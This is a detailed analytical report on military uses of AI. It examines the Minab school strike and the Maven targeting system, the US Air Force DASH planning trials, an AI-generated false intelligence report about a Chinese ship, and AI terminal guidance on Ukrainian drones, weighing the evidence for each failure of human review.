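The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own navy. The table combines Bloomberg's account, satellite analysis by Amnesty International, and The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, which described the military's preliminary findings in March.

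| When | What happened | Why the label survived |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the compound | Nobody updates the main US targeting database |
| 2018 | A commercial satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | The database still lists an IRGC facility |
| 2019 | US intelligence analysts notice the changes and record them | They use a system with no connection to the main database |
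| Before the strike | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passes the site to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking it as a military target | Officers should check old DIA data against newer imagery, but the label stays |
| Late February 2026 | The site goes into Maven and emerges as a recommended first-day target | Some staff expect Maven to flag outdated intelligence |
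| The same days | Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders review the target | Their confidence in the label remains high, and no civilian-harm specialist takes part |

The 2019 entry is the most frustrating step because it means someone in American intelligence had already noticed that the site had changed. Analysts who log an observation may reasonably think they have reported it, while targeting officers may reasonably assume that the main database contains what their colleagues know. Both groups could have done their jobs properly and the school would still have stayed on the list.

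The military also had little reason to revisit the entry in peacetime. The Times reported that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and had given the Iranian navy lower priority. President Trump then made the navy one of the war's main targets. Such a change is dangerous when a database is old, because planners turn to the entries that analysts have checked least.

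Planners could have used public information to check whether the building was a school. Military Times cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had its own website and was active on social media. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a long-established IRGC naval installation, so planners had reason to check carefully where the base ended.

According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that the officials who prepared the target had worked from seven-year-old satellite pictures in which the school did not appear. This is hard to explain, because pictures of that age would date from 2019, and commercial images from 2018 already showed the painted walls and the football pitch. The officials may have had a less detailed picture, or an older one than the report suggests. They may also have had a picture in which the school was visible and mistaken it for a military building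 because they expected one from the file. Better imagery would help in the first two cases but might not in the third.

### The strike and the dead

The bombing of Iran began at about 9:45 a.m. on a Saturday, a school day there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the provincial governor put the Minab strike at about 10:45, while a later reconstruction by the research group Forensic Architecture puts it at about 11:22. If the later time is right, teachers had already started phoning parents to collect their children, and some of the parents who came died at the school.

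Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the school had been "the intended point of impact". This is consistent with American accounts that the building had been mislabeled. The missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, so a more accurate weapon would still have hit the school.

Counts of the dead vary. The Inquirer reported at least 175 in March, and a 13 July letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), repeated that figure and put the number of children at about 120. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168.

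More recent totals are lower. Bloomberg's September investigation gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the final Iranian toll is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The number of children stayed close to 120 throughout. The early totals may have been too high because searchers found only fragments of many victims, and investigators were still matching remains to pupils by DNA in July. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes a slower method, recording each victim's name and age. The group's records support a figure of more than 100 schoolchildren.

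Even the lowest of these totals is exceptionally high. The senators wrote that if the reported figures are true, the strike is the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

### What rests on unnamed officials

Most of what the public knows about Maven's part in the strike comes from the Bloomberg investigation of 18 September 2026, which drew on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous current and former US officials. Some of them described the Pentagon's internal inquiry, but nobody outside the government can check their accounts against it.

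Other evidence supports parts of the story. Commercial satellite images show the wall and the playground. The New York Times had reported the DIA's wrong label six months earlier, also citing people briefed on the inquiry. Photographs of missile fragments from the site match Tomahawks, and the United States is the only party to the war that uses them.

Only the officials' word publicly supports several claims that matter more to the argument about speed, including the analysts' note in 2019, the cut from hours to minutes, the absence of a civilian-harm review and the account of staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence. Officials can also have reasons to stress one failure over another. An intelligence officer might prefer to blame the software, and someone who lost colleagues in the staff cuts might prefer to blame the cuts. The number of people interviewed makes an invented account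 unlikely, but it doesn't show how much weight the inquiry gives each failure.

Retellings have made the claim about AI even stronger. NDTV's opening says that the Pentagon knows its overreliance on AI "was behind the bloody tragedy". Bloomberg's own later report, carried in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, says that investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI all contributed. The known details better support Bloomberg's weaker claim.

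News reports also conflict on whether users were warned that the target's file was out of date. In early July CNN reported that users had ignored such warnings in the military's own intelligence systems, while officials cited by Bloomberg described people waiting for Maven to raise one. Both accounts could be true if the warning appeared in one system and the staff were working in another. But if the same people saw a warning and carried on, the lack of a warning from Maven cannot be the only reason they failed.

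### Blaming the data, the software or the people

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts largely supported the first claim, telling Bloomberg that the administration remains primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract specifies.

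That gap makes Minab different from the experiments on automation bias, in which people missed faults because they trusted a computer that monitored gauges imperfectly. Some of Central Command's staff seem to have trusted Maven to do a job that nobody had set it up to do. Telling them how accurate Maven was would not have corrected this mistake, because even a perfectly accurate system can miss errors that its users wrongly assume it checks for. It remains unclear why they expected this of Maven, but the software already combined more than a hundred sources, so they may have assumed that it also compared them with one another.

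Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", as Military Times reports. They pointed to the outdated data that people had compiled and fed into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, agreed, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. The error probably began with people. But months after they spoke, Bloomberg reported that some staff had relied on the software to catch old data, and a human mistake can survive because other people expect a machine to find it.

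In March, Central Command declined to tell the Inquirer whether AI had played a role in the strike, because of the pending investigation. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said AI helps staff process large amounts of information quickly while humans keep the final say over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab.

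Nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts them. People stayed in the loop at Minab, and the target passed through several kinds of specialist. The trouble is that reviewers protect against each other's mistakes only if they have different information. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing that a label is wrong. If each looks into the site independently, the chance that all five miss it is

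0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If the last four reviewers accept whatever the first one found, the chance stays at 50%, however senior they are. These percentages are invented, but the officials describe something close to the second case, in which everyone worked from a classification they all trusted. A longer chain of approvals may have increased that trust, because each signature gave the next reviewer another reason to think someone had checked.

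In May, Cooper testified to Congress that the school was "located on an active [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base". Minab's mayor said the compound had been closed for about 15 years. If Cooper is right about the base, planners had a reason to attack something nearby, but that wouldn't explain why they aimed at a separate walled building with a playground.

### Which failure would have been enough

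Public accounts describe four failings: an incorrect record, too little time, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on Maven. One way to separate them is to imagine, for each one, the same events with only that failing and then with only the other three.

| Failing | If it had been the only one | If it had been absent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | A proper check against current imagery would probably have caught it, but a routine approval might not | The school would not have been on the list as a military site |
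| Too little time | Reviewers would have hurried through a list that did not include the school | Reviewers could have looked for longer, but might still have trusted the label |
| Staff cuts | No effect on this building | A specialist might have reviewed the site, though no rule required it |
| Overreliance on Maven | No effect on this building, since its record would have been right | Staff might have checked the age of the intelligence themselves |

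Of the four factors, only the wrong record could have put the school on the list. It also comes closest to being enough to cause the strike by itself. The label had gone uncorrected for years before anyone was under time pressure, and reviewers who trust a database can approve a bad entry however much time they have. But the military expects some entries to be out of date, so officers are supposed to check them. The error led to deaths because that check also failed.

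Lack of time may not explain the failed check. If the staff had three days and needed half an hour to examine new imagery of each target, a thousand targets would have taken 500 hours, which 14 people could have covered by working 12 hours a day. Central Command surely had other work for its imagery specialists that week, and nobody has published how many specialists it had. But a headquarters that can organise a thousand strikes in a day could probably have assigned 14 people to examine the targets beforehand.

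Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. Under the same assumptions, at half an hour per target, ten specialists could have reviewed 720 of the 1,000 targets in three days, while one could have reviewed 72. If they picked targets at random, the chance of Minab being reviewed would have fallen from 72% to about 7%. A sensible team would improve those odds by starting with buildings close to homes and streets. But such reviews were not mandatory, so even the full team might never have received the Minab file.

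Overreliance on the software is the hardest factor to weigh, because the public does not know how many people expected Maven to flag old data or whether any of them handled this target. It could have been decisive if a single imagery specialist skipped a check because of that expectation, but it played no part in the deaths at Minab if the people who held it worked only on other targets.

Speed matters more across a whole campaign than in this one case. If one target record in a thousand is badly wrong and nobody catches the errors, a force that strikes 100 targets will probably make no such mistake, while one that strikes 13,000 can expect to make about 13. This rate is hypothetical, since nobody has published the real one. But a headquarters that speeds up its strikes without speeding up its checks will make more of these errors, even if its data and software are no worse.

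### What changed afterwards

Palantir added a function to Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the staff had believed they already had this check.

The new function's value depends on which data it can access. If it had searched only the main targeting database, it would have found the same IRGC label at Minab and no inconsistency. To detect the error, it would have needed access to the system that held the 2019 note or to recent images of the playground. No public test shows how many wrong targets it catches or how often it raises a false alarm, and reviewers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. If CNN's report is correct, users had already ignored warnings about the Minab target.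 People may also do less checking of their own if the function performs steadily, as in the gauge experiments.

According to Military Times, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a programme of record, with an established place in the defence budget, and pushed all the armed services to adopt it by September 2026.

The civilian-harm staff shows less sign of recovery. In 2018, after nearly two decades of operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, Congress first required the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian harm, according to Just Security. A 2021 Airwars study estimated that US operations in those three countries and four others had killed more than 20,000 civilians. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws, one requiring a working policy on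 civilian casualties and the other a centre devoted to protecting civilians. The finding shows that the shortage continued after the strike, but it covers the military as a whole and does not establish what would have happened at Minab without the shortage.

Cooper told Congress that Central Command was focusing on better ways to reduce civilian harm. In October it hosted a symposium on the subject at its Tampa headquarters, with technical experts and some foreign allies. The command's spokesman described such meetings as a regular part of its culture, so the symposium is weak evidence of a new procedure. A rule requiring planners to check recent imagery before approving an old target would be much stronger evidence, but Central Command has not announced one.

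### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough about it. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command but has not released the general's name. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July CNN reported that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review connected with the strike, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

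By late October 2026 the Pentagon had still not published the investigation. The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff they planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though the date was not final. Officials familiar with the inquiry said it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said publicly that it was still under way.

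That position could matter because the House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it. The deadline would never arrive if the report stayed officially unfinished. The Senate's version would impose a more immediate penalty, blocking much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he submits unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to AP (2026). In mid-October negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final text.

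In September, without waiting for the Pentagon's report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's report is not binding and cannot show what the American reviewers saw on their screens. The Pentagon's investigators interviewed people involved in the strike, so their report may record who last opened the Minab file, how old its imagery was and whether a warning appeared.

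## AI in staff work: US Air Force planning trials and a false intelligence report

The reviewers at Minab worked from a list of recommended targets. Staff work starts earlier, when officers read the intelligence, decide what matters and draft the few plans a commander will compare. Software has begun to do some of this work, so it can shape a decision well before anyone approves it.

Suppose scouts find a rocket launcher beside a village, and the staff offers the commander three plans: bomb it tonight, bomb it at dawn or shell it. He can reject all three, but if nobody lists the option of watching the launcher until it drives away from the houses, he may never think of it. Whoever writes the list therefore shapes his decision. Human staffs also leave options out, and a tired planner may stop at the first three ideas. Software that proposes thirty could widen the commander's choice, provided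 he has time to look at them and they don't all leave out the same thing.

### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of planning software in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, part of the 505th Command and Control Wing, hosted them. Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Programmers spent a week or two writing software for one step of the managers' job, and the Air Force then compared results with and without it. Four companies and a team of Air Force coders entered the first trial, and six companies and an Air Force team entered each of the other two.

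Most of the figures come from the Air Force. Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), written for the wing's public affairs office, describes the first trial, and Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers the second. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, published an account of the third, *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. The times for the second trial come from a general whom reporters interviewed (see, for example, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

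| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue | No figures given | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions | Software made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially as accurate as people, though some plans would not have worked |
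| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write plans that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of human plans workable, 97% for the best program |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their usual tools, and then a similar one with the new software. The practice from the first fight would probably have made them faster in the second even without the software. Giving half of the crews the software first would have removed this problem.

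The Air Force judged which plans in DASH 3 were workable. It also organised the trial and wants this kind of software, so an outside panel's verdict would have been more convincing. Neither DVIDS nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which plans a program had written.

### How many plans a commander can compare

The software in DASH 2 delivered its plans about 120 times as fast as the human staff. Since it also delivered more of them, Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference per plan. Both figures measure only the writing. Somebody still has to check the plans, and people check no faster than before. The time to a decision is roughly

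time to write the plans + number of plans × time to check each one.

If checking each plan takes two minutes (an invented figure), the human staff needs 22 minutes to write and check its three plans (16 + 3 × 2). The software needs 8 seconds to write its ten plans, but checking them takes 20 minutes, so the total saving is only about two minutes. If the commander checks only the software's top three plans, the total falls to about six minutes, but he then relies on the software to pick the best three. The seven-fold gain in DASH 1 is probably closer to what a headquarters would notice, because it measured the decision time of people and software together.

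The number of options can be far larger than ten. Henley reports that in DASH 2 two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. For each company, that is about 300 options per problem, or about one every 0.6 seconds. At two minutes per option, a commander would need about ten hours to check the options for a single problem. Comparing the options with each other is harder still, since n plans make n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Three plans make 3 pairs, ten make 45 and 300 make 44,850.

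Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told DVIDS that programs explore many courses of action and commanders carry out only some, which keeps alternatives open as the situation changes. This is sensible because if a tanker aircraft breaks down, a plan that needs less fuel may already exist.

The two companies' programs ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). The ranking makes 300 options usable, but it also settles much of the decision because it determines which plans the commander sees first. If programmers give fuel slightly more weight and the risk to civilians slightly less, a plan could drop from second place to fiftieth, and a busy commander would never learn that it existed.

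### Mistakes in the plans

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told reporters that the plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed without accounting for cloud. A plan like that looks normal, so a reviewer has to know how the sensor works and think of the weather to spot the flaw.

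Henley's claim that the software was as accurate as people can still be true, because human staffs also write bad plans. But their mistakes may vary more. Three officers drafting three plans may each forget something different, while a program that doesn't account for cloud will make that mistake in all ten of its plans, leaving the commander with ten options that could fail for the same reason.

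A shared fault is also easier to fix. Henley reports that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. No commander can improve a whole staff that quickly. But until somebody makes the adjustment, about 90 of every 300 plans from such a program would be invalid, most for the same reason.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports several reasons, most of them from Ohlund himself, to be cautious about the apparent large improvement to 97% in DASH 3. The organisers deliberately gave participants tasks outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people under pressure forgot or misremembered them. The company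 behind the best program had reformatted every spreadsheet so that its software could read the data. The comparison was also between the best program and the human participants in general, not the best human team.

DVIDS reports that the simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The result therefore doesn't show that the programs had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning output that a program has made up, but failing to account for cloud is an omission, so a plan could still be bad without containing any hallucinations.

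Even so, a gap of 97% to 48% is too wide to dismiss. Staff officers in a real war also meet unfamiliar problems, work under stress and forget what they have read. How much the gap matters depends on whether somebody can pick out the good plans. If a staff offers three plans, and each independently has a 48% chance of being workable, the chance that at least one is workable is

1 − 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 86%.

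A commander who can recognise a workable plan gets one from this staff 86% of the time. The rate falls to 48% if the commander picks at random, and such a commander would do much better with the software.

Recognising a good plan takes expertise. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses of AI, in which people still have a "fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like. By that standard, matching one weapon to one target is a better starting point than planning an operation across air, space and cyberspace. DASH moved from matching weapons to planning such operations within a few months. However, Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 programs was ready for operational use, and that writing plans is one of 13 steps in the Air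 Force's model of the process.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She was sceptical at first but came to trust the software during the trial. Starting from the software's draft lets it frame the plan, because an officer who improves a draft will usually keep its main idea.

The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with a larger trial called MASH, according to Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (2026). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed much faster decisions, but that analysis was continuing. In July a Space Force officer led a mixed crew in another DASH, with software that assessed each run as it happened. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or quality. Ohlund now wants to test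 people on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face but much harder to score, because the percentage of valid plans means little if judges disagree about which plans are valid.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials found the mistake.

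Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN's sources, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, into a chatbot. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo, the sources said. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

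Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the public and secret material. Ynet reports that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed in both kinds. The difference matters because an analyst who had selected the intercepts would probably have read them, but may never have looked at the evidence for the claim if the chatbot fetched them.

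CNN's sources were anonymous, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Their letter says the Pacific branch distributed the report, whereas in CNN's account the branch supplied the original intelligence.

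### The checks that failed and the one that worked

The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's claim with the manifest, but either skipped this check or found the claim convincing. Several sources told CNN that young analysts in particular are used to such tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account from Știrile ProTV. This is their colleagues' impression, and nobody has published a comparison of younger and older analysts.

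A second person could have reviewed the report before it went out, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is no public information on which checks it passed through. Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, so whether a report gets a second review may depend on the office.

The commanders who received the report had a third chance to catch the error, but it was formatted like any other report and they treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Using AI even just for formatting can do harm, because readers take the standard format as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources. A rough note labeled as a chatbot's reading of a manifest would have prompted questions.

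Tidy presentation can hide disagreement as well as weak evidence. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion writer's example about an evening in 2011, when President Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. They had seen much the same evidence but gave different estimates. The writer imagines a program merging their views into a single probability of 63.7%, which would have looked more precise but hidden their disagreement and the reasons for it.

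Officials stopped the operation only shortly before the boarding, after they examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. Nobody has explained publicly what made them look again. They had time partly because boarding a ship takes preparation, and a cargo ship can't get far in the meantime. If the report had led to a missile strike, they might have had much less time. A boarding party would also have learned that the report was false by opening the cargo, but only after armed Americans had climbed aboard a Chinese ship.

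Human analysts also misjudge cargoes without using AI, and no public figures show whether AI makes such errors more common. One source told CNN that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but didn't say how many. Wider use of AI does create more opportunities for them. In September 2025 a senior Pentagon official said that under 2% of its workforce used AI at work, The War Zone reported. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million of the Pentagon's roughly three million people have since used its AI platform, GenAI.mil. Some intelligence officials also told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, which leaves less time to check records such as cargo manifests.

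### What faster staff work leaves to people

The trials measured how much a headquarters might gain in speed and quality by letting software draft its plans. A bad plan in Las Vegas did no harm because Air Force evaluators examined it afterwards and marked it as unworkable. A headquarters at war has no such panel, so its own officers must check each plan before anyone acts, as officials did when they reread the report on the Chinese ship. Any calculation of how much faster the software makes a decision should include the time spent checking, but neither Henley nor DVIDS reports how long the evaluators needed for each plan.

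The near miss shows that one late check can be enough, but it is a single case that became known because the check succeeded.

Neither case shows whether staff officers lose the ability to plan or to weigh intelligence after years of working with AI. Each trial lasted about two weeks, and CNN's sources described a single report. But in DASH 1 the Air Force recorded how battle managers performed without the new software, which gives it a baseline for measuring any loss of skill later.

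## Drones in Ukraine: handing over the last seconds of an attack

On many Ukrainian drones, software takes over after a person has chosen a target, whereas the planning software in Las Vegas did its work before anyone had chosen one. The pilot flies most of the way, marks a vehicle on the screen and lets go of the controls, and a small onboard computer steers the drone into the vehicle. Engineers call this terminal guidance. Makers and soldiers give several reasons for using it, and speed is seldom the main one.

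### From lock to impact

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, said Ukraine would produce more than 7 million of them in 2026 (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*).

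NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot flew towards a car that an employee was driving and selected it as the target. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can control the last 500 metres of a flight. It keeps an image of the target, looks for the target in the camera picture and adjusts the drone's course to stay on it. The Kyiv Independent compares this with the focus tracking in a digital camera.

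Finding a target is harder than following one. AURA AI, a module from the company DOD Solution, helps pilots find targets. According to РБК-Україна's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали штучний інтелект AURA AI*, it draws boxes around possible targets, including some the pilot might have overlooked. The pilot still confirms the attack before the module completes it, but the software has suggested where to look.

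Ukraine's mid-range drones, which attack supply routes up to 200 km behind the front, may hand over more of the attack. In June 2026 the defence ministry said that operators fly these drones to an assigned area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, 2026). But a spokesman for Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, said in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a human always authorises a strike. Both statements could be true if the operator still approves each target over a working link, or if "authorise" includes sending a drone to search an area. In the second case, a drone could hit a truck that nobody has looked at, and civilians drive on some of the same roads.

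### Jamming, the horizon and tired pilots

Azhnyuk told NPR that a country that refuses to use AI for decisions will lose, because Russian systems can decide "in microseconds" while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". But his own drone leaves the choice of target to the pilot and takes over only the steering, which a person has time to do. At 100 km/h, a drone takes about 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and Ukrainian pilots routinely steered by hand through those seconds. Research reported by Breaking Defense (2025) found that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Kyiv ordered in 2024, or about one in 200, definitely used AI guidance.

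Jammers drown out the radio signals between pilot and drone, and reportedly bring down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* reports that Russian jamming increasingly cuts the link in the last seconds of flight. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, likewise describes Ukraine's work on image recognition as a response to electronic warfare and lost signals.

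A pilot can also lose the link without any jamming, because the curve of the earth blocks radio signals near the ground. Over flat terrain, the greatest distance at which a drone can receive a signal is roughly

distance in km = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √drone height), with heights in metres.

A pilot using a 10-metre antenna to attack a truck 30 km away would lose the signal while the drone was still about 17 metres up. Hills and trees would block the signal sooner. Software that has already locked on to the truck can finish the dive without it.

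Fibre-optic drones offer a good test of whether pilots hand over the last seconds because the attack is too fast for them to steer. These drones trail a thin cable that jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can steer to the end. The cable would not help if speed were the problem, yet 24 Канал describes fibre-optic control as the main answer to jamming before makers turned to AI modules, and a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that he expected to see more of it.

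A shortage of skilled pilots is more closely related to tempo. Breaking Defense mentions pilots who are too tired, frightened or poorly trained to steer accurately. If Ukraine used all 7 million drones within a year, its crews would have to fly about 19,000 a day. If each pilot flew ten a day, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would take 1,900 pilots, plus others to relieve them and replace casualties. This is a problem of volume, which a country with more people could solve by training more pilots. But Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said the country "currently lacks the human and economic resources for a large-scale war", according to Euromaidan Press (2025).

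Terminal guidance only partly eases the pilot shortage. It can compensate for unsteady piloting and reduce wasted flights, but each drone still needs a pilot until it locks onto its target. Azhnyuk's hope of multiplying Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", reported by the Kyiv Independent, depends on full autonomy.

Speed better explains why pilots hand control of interceptor drones to software. Ukraine uses these drones against Shaheds, the attack drones that Russia launches in large groups. A Shahed flying at 180 km/h covers 3 km a minute, so a pilot who takes an extra minute to find it may never catch it. DroneXL (2026) described a demonstration of the P1-SUN, an interceptor that costs about $1,000. The pilot flew towards a decoy until its shape was clear on the screen, ordered the software to follow it, released the sticks and finally pressed a button for the strike. The software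 shortened the search and chase, where pilots lose most of their time.

Interceptor pilots, like the air-defence crews, cannot choose the pace of an engagement. But this pilot saw the object before handing over control, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw only a symbol on a screen.

### Claimed hit rates

The most impressive figures come from people who sell the technology, and soldiers who have tested it are more cautious.

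| Who | Result with guidance | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azhnyuk | Hits rose from 20% to 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade | Kyiv Independent |
| The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, which makes the Kolibri drone | Combat missions two to four times as effective | Makers' estimates, without details of the testing | 24 Канал |
| "Michael", commander of the Typhoon drone unit | "Quite inconclusive" | A couple of field tests, in which targets had to stand out clearly from the background | Euromaidan Press |
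| Bohdan, the pilot in the 110th Brigade | Poor against moving targets | His unit's tests | Euromaidan Press |

The 80% figure also appears in Euromaidan Press's summary of a 2024 Reuters report, in which a Ukrainian official predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could reach about that rate. This repetition is not additional evidence for the figure.

Azhnyuk and Michael could both be right. The software can raise the hit rate a great deal even if it steers slightly worse than a good pilot. Without guidance,

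chance of a hit = chance of reaching lock range × chance that the link then holds × pilot's accuracy.

As an invented example, suppose 90% of drones get close enough to lock on, only 25% of those keep their link to the pilot until the end of the attack because of jamming, and a skilled pilot with a link hits 90% of the time. The overall hit rate is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 20%. Software that needs no link but hits only 85% of the time would raise it to 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%. Without jamming, the overall hit rate with the pilot would be 81%, slightly better than with the software. A unit's results would therefore depend on how much jamming there is where it fights.

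Guidance software cannot help a drone that loses its link before locking onto a target. If jamming brought down half of all drones before they came within range, the software could not raise the hit rate above 50%. An 80% hit rate therefore means either that most drones in that area got within range or that the figure counts only drones that locked on. A fair test would fly guided and unguided drones in the same sector during the same weeks and count every launch.

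*Ukranian Drones*, a press account of the fighting in 2025, describes a semi-autonomous drone called the Bumblebee hitting a warehouse in Borysivka that human-piloted drones had missed. It was unclear whether the strike had harmed any Russian soldiers. In September 2026 the defence ministry said that it and Brave1 had tested modules from seven makers against moving ground targets, and that six had passed and been recommended for purchase (Шподарева, 2026, *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*). The software may have improved since Bohdan's unit tried it, but passing on a test range does not show how often the modules would hit targets in combat.

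Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a drone company, estimates that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate is about finding targets, so it doesn't contradict a high hit rate after a pilot has marked one. If software found 45% of the vehicles in an area and hit 80% of those, it would hit 36% of all the vehicles there.

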